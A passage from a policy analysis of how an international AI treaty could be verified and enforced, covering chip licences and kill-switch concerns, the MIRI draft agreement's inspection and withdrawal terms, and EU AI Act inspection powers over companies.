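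The IAEA already has instruments that transmit data from nuclear plants, but the equivalents for AI are less mature. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that someone still had to design or find suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures, and many of the technologies they covered were unbuilt or lacked serious testing. A host would also want to examine every device, especially after reports that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's relay equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides vet the devices thoroughly.

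### Foreign parts, repairs and updates

Foreign suppliers could stop delivering parts after a withdrawal. This requires no new technology, but like a chip embargo it works slowly. If 10% of a party's chips failed every year and it could not replace them, about 73,000 of an initial 100,000 would still work after three years. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 40 days instead of 29. Ending software updates would work even more slowly, because the installed version would keep running.

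Suppliers have more influence over a country's ability to make new chips. The MATCH Act, the third of the pending bills, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Such companies would also need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing. This happens to help verification, because a government can threaten to end a service only while its companies still provide it.

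The United States has already used up much of this influence over China. According to Faisal, Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter, but had stopped selling the stronger H200, which Washington allows case by case. Beijing denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own replacements. An agreement that relied on supply dependence would have to restore some trade first.

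### The owner has the chip

Anyone who physically possesses a device can study it, open it and try to disable its controls. A government can do this in well-equipped laboratories and practise on a few chips for years before it withdraws. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against such an opponent.

Supporters of licences can reply that a lock is useful if it takes long enough to break. If technicians had to work on each chip separately and could unlock 500 a day, they would need 200 days for 100,000 chips. Giving each chip its own key helps, because breaking one chip then doesn't unlock the others. Inspectors could also check samples for tampering while they still had access. But if the inspected party found a flaw that it could exploit with software, it might unlock the whole stock almost at once, and nobody could rule out such a flaw in advance.

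Licences therefore protect well against smugglers and companies, but may not protect against a major power that has prepared to withdraw. Other governments should assume that a licence will probably delay such a power, but plan in case it fails on the first day.

### Why an off-switch may keep states out

A renewable licence lets somebody else turn off a country's AI. A government whose hospitals, banks and armed forces used licensed chips would have to worry about blackmail, mistakes and theft of the signing keys, so it might reasonably refuse to join. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over a mere suspicion that the H20 chip, which China was eager to buy, had tracking and remote shutdown functions. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

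Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The voting rule matters as much here as it did for snapback. If five governments each hold part of the signing key and a renewal needs all five, any one of them can shut down another's chips by refusing to sign. If renewals are automatic unless all five object, the departing party can keep its own chips running by not objecting. Letting any three renew avoids both problems because no single government can decide the result, but the two main rivals would then argue over which governments should hold the other three parts of the key.

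Unlike the American bills, the licence could also apply equally to every party. It could exempt some chips for essential services. An exemption for 1,000 H100-equivalents would be safe under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but not under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

States accept some dependence of this kind. Iran runs its Bushehr power plant on Russian fuel, and Russia could refuse to supply more. But a reactor can operate for a year or more on the fuel it has, which leaves time to settle a dispute or find another source, while a weekly licence leaves only a few days. Quick expiry makes a short licence good at stopping a breakout but also hard to accept, and no voting rule fully removes that conflict. Governments would probably agree to such a licence only if they feared uncontrolled AI more than one another.

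### Chips already in use

Today's AI chips don't need a treaty body's permission to run. Petrie's firmware method might work on some of them, but their owners would have to install it and would have reason to withhold a few chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one kind of tamper-resistant add-on could be ready for existing chips in under two years. It would place a secure processor beside the chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Baker and colleagues think that insecure chips may need to be replaced for on-chip controls to work.

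New chips would gradually outnumber the old ones. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a licence, the unlicensed share would fall to an eighth after three years. This would help if the danger depends on a party's share of the world's chips, but much less if it depends on how many chips the party has, because the old chips could do as much as before until they wore out.

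American law cannot require a licence in chips made in China, so China would have to add it, and other governments would have to confirm that the finished chip contained no way to bypass it. One possible method is to compare a scan of the chip's physical layout with its published design, but Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

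## Treaty clauses that plan for withdrawal

A licensing body that can switch off a party's chips needs rules for when to do so, and governments need rules for when to respond with sanctions or force. The most detailed attempt to write such rules for AI is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They offer it as an example for negotiators and describe its numbers as best guesses.

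### Inspection, dispute and force in the MIRI draft

The draft sets up an Executive Council and a technical body that coordinates inspections and keeps a register of chips. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Either member can veto a decision of the technical body. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 adds that the two countries might remain the only members.

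If one party suspects another of running a hidden data centre, the accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. The accuser can ask the council for a challenge inspection if the explanation is unconvincing, or straight away if it has credible information. Once the council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

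If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A party with credible evidence may take such action without asking the council first. Except in emergencies, it should try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council before acting. It must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

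The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove intent. It makes no similar presumption about a party that refuses an inspection or misses the five-day deadline. In those cases, the accuser can only take the matter to the council.

### What a party could compute before the deadlines

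The table uses the same 100,000 H100-equivalents as the breakout calculation, and the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

| Step in the draft | Time allowed | Computation in that time | Multiple of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a site after the council agrees | 24 hours | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 |
| Acknowledge a concern | 36 hours | 5.2 × 10^24 | 5 |
| Explain | 5 days | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17 |
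| Explain, then open the site | 6 days | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |

The last row assumes that the council decides instantly. Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and they acknowledge that even five days may be too many. A run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would be a gross violation, but it is only about four times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 took, so with 2025 methods it would be unlikely to produce anything close to superintelligence.

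The deadlines suit small hidden sites better than large declared ones. A cluster of fewer than about 5,800 H100-equivalents could not finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in five days unless it had started before the accuser raised the concern. A party with 100,000 H100-equivalents would more likely have them in a declared data centre with inspectors inside. If it expelled the inspectors, everyone would know within hours and there would be nothing left to clarify, but the draft has no faster procedure for that case short of sanctions or force.

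### Whether the party leaving could block an inspection

If the United States or China gives notice of withdrawal, it would keep its council seat during the notice period, because nothing in the withdrawal article removes it. It could then refuse consent to a challenge inspection, and later to a finding that it had broken the agreement. It could also reject the inspectors, since both the inspected party and the party requesting the inspection must approve them. A country outside the council has no veto of its own, but either of the two council members could veto on its behalf.

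Neither council member can block the other's satellites, sanctions or Protective Actions. If China refused an inspection, the United States would therefore have the right to attack a data centre but not to inspect it. The American veto would also cover the review, so the United States could prevent the council from finding that its attack was unjustified.

The design is sensibly motivated, since no AI agreement would be worth much without these two countries, and neither is likely to accept a body in which others can outvote it. Scher and colleagues also expect each to insist on verifying the other with its own people. But these concerns can be met without a veto over inspections. Under New START, each side was entitled to 18 inspections a year. The MIRI draft could likewise let each party use its quota of 20 without anyone else's approval.

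An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had no veto. A council of 15 approved challenge inspections by majority. *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If a two-member council used the same rule, neither member could vote when one accused the other, so the inspection would always go ahead.

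Even a good voting rule is useless if no government requests an inspection. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) still called the procedure "uncharted territory" 23 years after the Convention entered into force. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that governments tend not to accuse a violator backed by a great power. They propose letting unusual readings from chip monitors trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation.

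### Who should inspect

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more than two parties, international organisations supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases. These organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and sensors were in two-party treaties.

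Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own new inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as its main tool and site visits as a backup. The data only partly support this, because they show what states agreed to, not whether it worked, and the analysis came out of a two-day workshop. States may also have chosen international inspectors simply because a hundred governments can't all inspect one another.

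The MIRI draft mixes the two approaches. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and give written approval before anyone in a member country starts a run above 10^22 FLOP. This reassures the two rivals but requires every other member to admit officials from both. Permanent presence has a good precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked the trucks coming out. No check required a vote, and the Soviet Union could have stopped the checks only by openly sending the inspectors home.

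An international inspectorate would have trouble hiring. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments or companies could lend their own experts, but that would risk repeating UNSCOM's trouble with national intelligence services.

### The price of leaving

A party leaving the MIRI agreement must cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or transfer them to council-approved custody outside the country. After it leaves, other parties may still attack if they have credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond those they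 found in earlier treaties.

At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a country with a million H100s would give up hardware worth about $31 billion, along with every service that ran on it. If it expelled the inspectors without notice instead, it would keep the chips and face the same threat of attack. Even 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in the 12 months it would otherwise have spent giving up its chips. A government that has decided to race therefore has no reason to leave lawfully. The article would be more useful to a government that objects to the cost or intrusion of the agreement and wants to prove that it isn't racing.

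A member of the MIRI team later admitted in an online discussion that they had little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms and expected governments to negotiate them heavily. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI wrote that member states that wanted to leave would pose an "outsized risk", because members would probably hold most of the world's AI hardware.

Finke proposes a much easier exit, and surveys the terms of older treaties.

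| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| START (1991) | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Extraordinary events, and a party at war stays bound until the war ends |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 12 months | No notice in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | No reason needed, but the treaty then ends for everyone |
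| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Extraordinary events, and surrender of chips |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. A year's notice would give the remaining parties more warning, but it would make a law-abiding member wait while the outsider caught up. Roughly 70% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study have notice periods longer than four months.

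If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under general treaty law, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Omitting the clause would therefore close the legal route out, but fewer governments would sign. Finke also warns that a party with too little freedom is more likely to break the agreement.

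Finke's agreement would end after five years. In that time a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits, and if the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A dissatisfied government could wait for the end of the term instead of breaking the rules. But an extension needs the parties' agreement, so a large power could end the agreement in year five by refusing to extend it, without giving notice, citing a reason or handing over any chips. Finke also points out that companies expecting the limits to end could spend the last year preparing.

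### Denial and its automatic consequences

A treaty could set a factual test for denial of access, so that no vote is needed. For example, the head of the inspectorate would certify a denial if inspectors had given proper notice and were still outside the gate 24 hours later. The test would also have to cover access to records and people, because a host can open an empty building, as Iraq did in 1998. It would need exceptions for fires and fighting, and parties would argue about those exceptions. Under such a rule, a quarrel over one visa could become a formal breach, which may deter governments that expect such quarrels.

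Automatic alarms should have milder consequences than a certified refusal. If each of 1,000 monitored data centres raised one false alarm every three years, inspectors would receive nearly one a day. An alarm might therefore lead only to a visit. After a certified refusal, exporters could stop chip deliveries and the licensing body could stop renewing licences unless a large majority of members voted to continue. As with snapback, a vote would be needed to prevent the penalties rather than to impose them.

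Automatic penalties leave less room for diplomacy, which won inspectors some extra access in Iran after 2003. But there is less time to negotiate under an AI agreement, because a forbidden training run may take only weeks. A reasonable compromise would be to make reversible steps, such as halting deliveries, automatic and let governments decide whether to use sanctions or force.

### What to seal or hand over

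The MIRI draft would require a departing party to give up nearly all its computing power. A milder clause could require it to seal the fast connections between groups of chips, which would hamper large training runs, and to hand over a final chip register and its monitoring logs. Under the draft, members already update the register every 90 days, so the others would have a fairly recent list even if the party refused to provide a final one. These terms would burden signatories less, but the party could break the seals as soon as the inspectors left.

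A treaty could keep some duties in force after a state withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. States can come to resent such a clause, and IISD's *Model Inter Se Agreement to Neutralize the Survival Clause* (2024) offers text they can use to cancel it among themselves. An AI treaty could require that chips a party bought as a member stay under monitoring for ten years after it withdraws. This would give the other governments a legal claim on the chips, but without access they would still need licences or other controls to enforce it.

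### Inspection data and national intelligence

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors should pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. The earlier version kept information about declared training runs confidential unless the agency found a violation.

The change lets the two governments check the technical body's conclusions for themselves, but it also makes membership less attractive to other countries. A third country would be sending the locations of its chips to the two governments most able to destroy them, under an agreement that allows them to do so. Iran already uses a similar argument for refusing to report on its uranium.

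A stricter clause could keep raw data and exact locations with the inspectorate and give governments only its findings, although inspectors would still remember what the buildings looked like. National analysts could not then check the work, and a government that distrusted the inspectorate might not accept its conclusions. Negotiators could allow each government to examine the raw data in a sealed room when it disputes a finding.

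### Inspectors in a building that might be bombed

The draft's inspection, dispute and force articles contain no rule for protecting inspectors, even though they would work in the data centres that another party might attack. Air strikes have twice forced the IAEA to stop work in Iran.

A treaty could forbid attacks on a site while inspectors are inside and require an attacker to give them time to leave. But a party could then use inspectors to shield a forbidden training run, and their departure would warn it of an attack. A less ambitious clause would separate evacuation from withdrawal. If the inspectorate pulled its staff out for safety, the host would not be in breach, but it would have to keep the sensors connected and readmit inspectors within, say, ten days after the fighting ended. A host that expected another attack might still refuse, but it could not argue that the treaty had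 lapsed.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons deals with the legal part of this problem by keeping a party at war bound until the war ends. A similar clause in an AI agreement would prevent a state from leaving when it felt most threatened, and some states would object to it for that reason.

MIRI's draft lists the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for Protective Actions. Inspectors lost access after both. Under the draft, the target is also expected not to retaliate or treat a measured attack as provocative, but it is hard to believe a nuclear power would respond that way. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, and that explicit rules strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. The rules might restrain the attacker, but one way an action can end is for the coalition to certify that the dangerous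 work has stopped, which would probably require access to the bombed site.

### Terms of return

A treaty should specify how a state can reverse its decision to withdraw. Zuccari (2026) describes African practice that expressly recognises a right to revoke a withdrawal. An AI treaty could let a state revoke its notice of withdrawal but not pause it, so that any later notice would have to run for the full period. This would avoid a dispute like the one over North Korea's one remaining day of notice.

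Violations during the absence are a harder problem, since a party may keep hiding them if, like Iraq after 1995, it expects no relief for admitting them. A clause could restore some rights in stages, for example when the party returned the chip register, admitted inspectors and explained any missing computing time. It could also reduce penalties for violations that the party disclosed itself within 90 days. Such leniency makes returning easier, but it also lowers the penalty for a short period of cheating.

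### A coalition that some countries never join

MIRI argues that its agreement could work without every country. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and the machines to make them, ban imports of outsiders' AI services, and offer one another access to supervised computing power. Without replacements, the stock of chips outside the coalition would gradually shrink.

This gives small and medium-sized countries a strong reason to stay in. The reason is much weaker for the United States and China, the two countries the agreement depends on. American companies design most AI chips, so if the United States left, the coalition would lose part of the supply chain it was using as leverage. China depends more on foreign suppliers but is working to replace them. MIRI also warns that members with their own hardware might give up and join a race if they doubted that anyone could stop it.

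The post calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how to deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. They are good examples of pressure, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and the IAEA still cannot check Iran's enriched uranium.

### When the inspected party is a company

Governments have much more power over companies than over one another. Since 2 August 2026, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to a model and its source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules also covered model weights and their hosting infrastructure.

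Refusal is an offence in itself. The Commission's request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 101* (2024), a provider that intentionally or negligently withholds access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, by the estimate in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

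Under the EU AI Act, a company has no vote on whether it has refused to cooperate. It can challenge a fine in court, but it remains subject to the law while it sells its models in Europe. A fine does not give inspectors access to the company's computers, however, and the company might prefer to pay or to give up the European market. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a government's secret project.

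A treaty could adopt the written request with a deadline and a stated penalty. It could also require each member to pass laws that compel its companies to admit inspectors, as the United States did for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. If a company refused, its government would have, say, five days to make it comply before the refusal counted as the government's own. In countries where inspectors need a warrant to enter private premises, a court challenge by the company could easily take longer than that.
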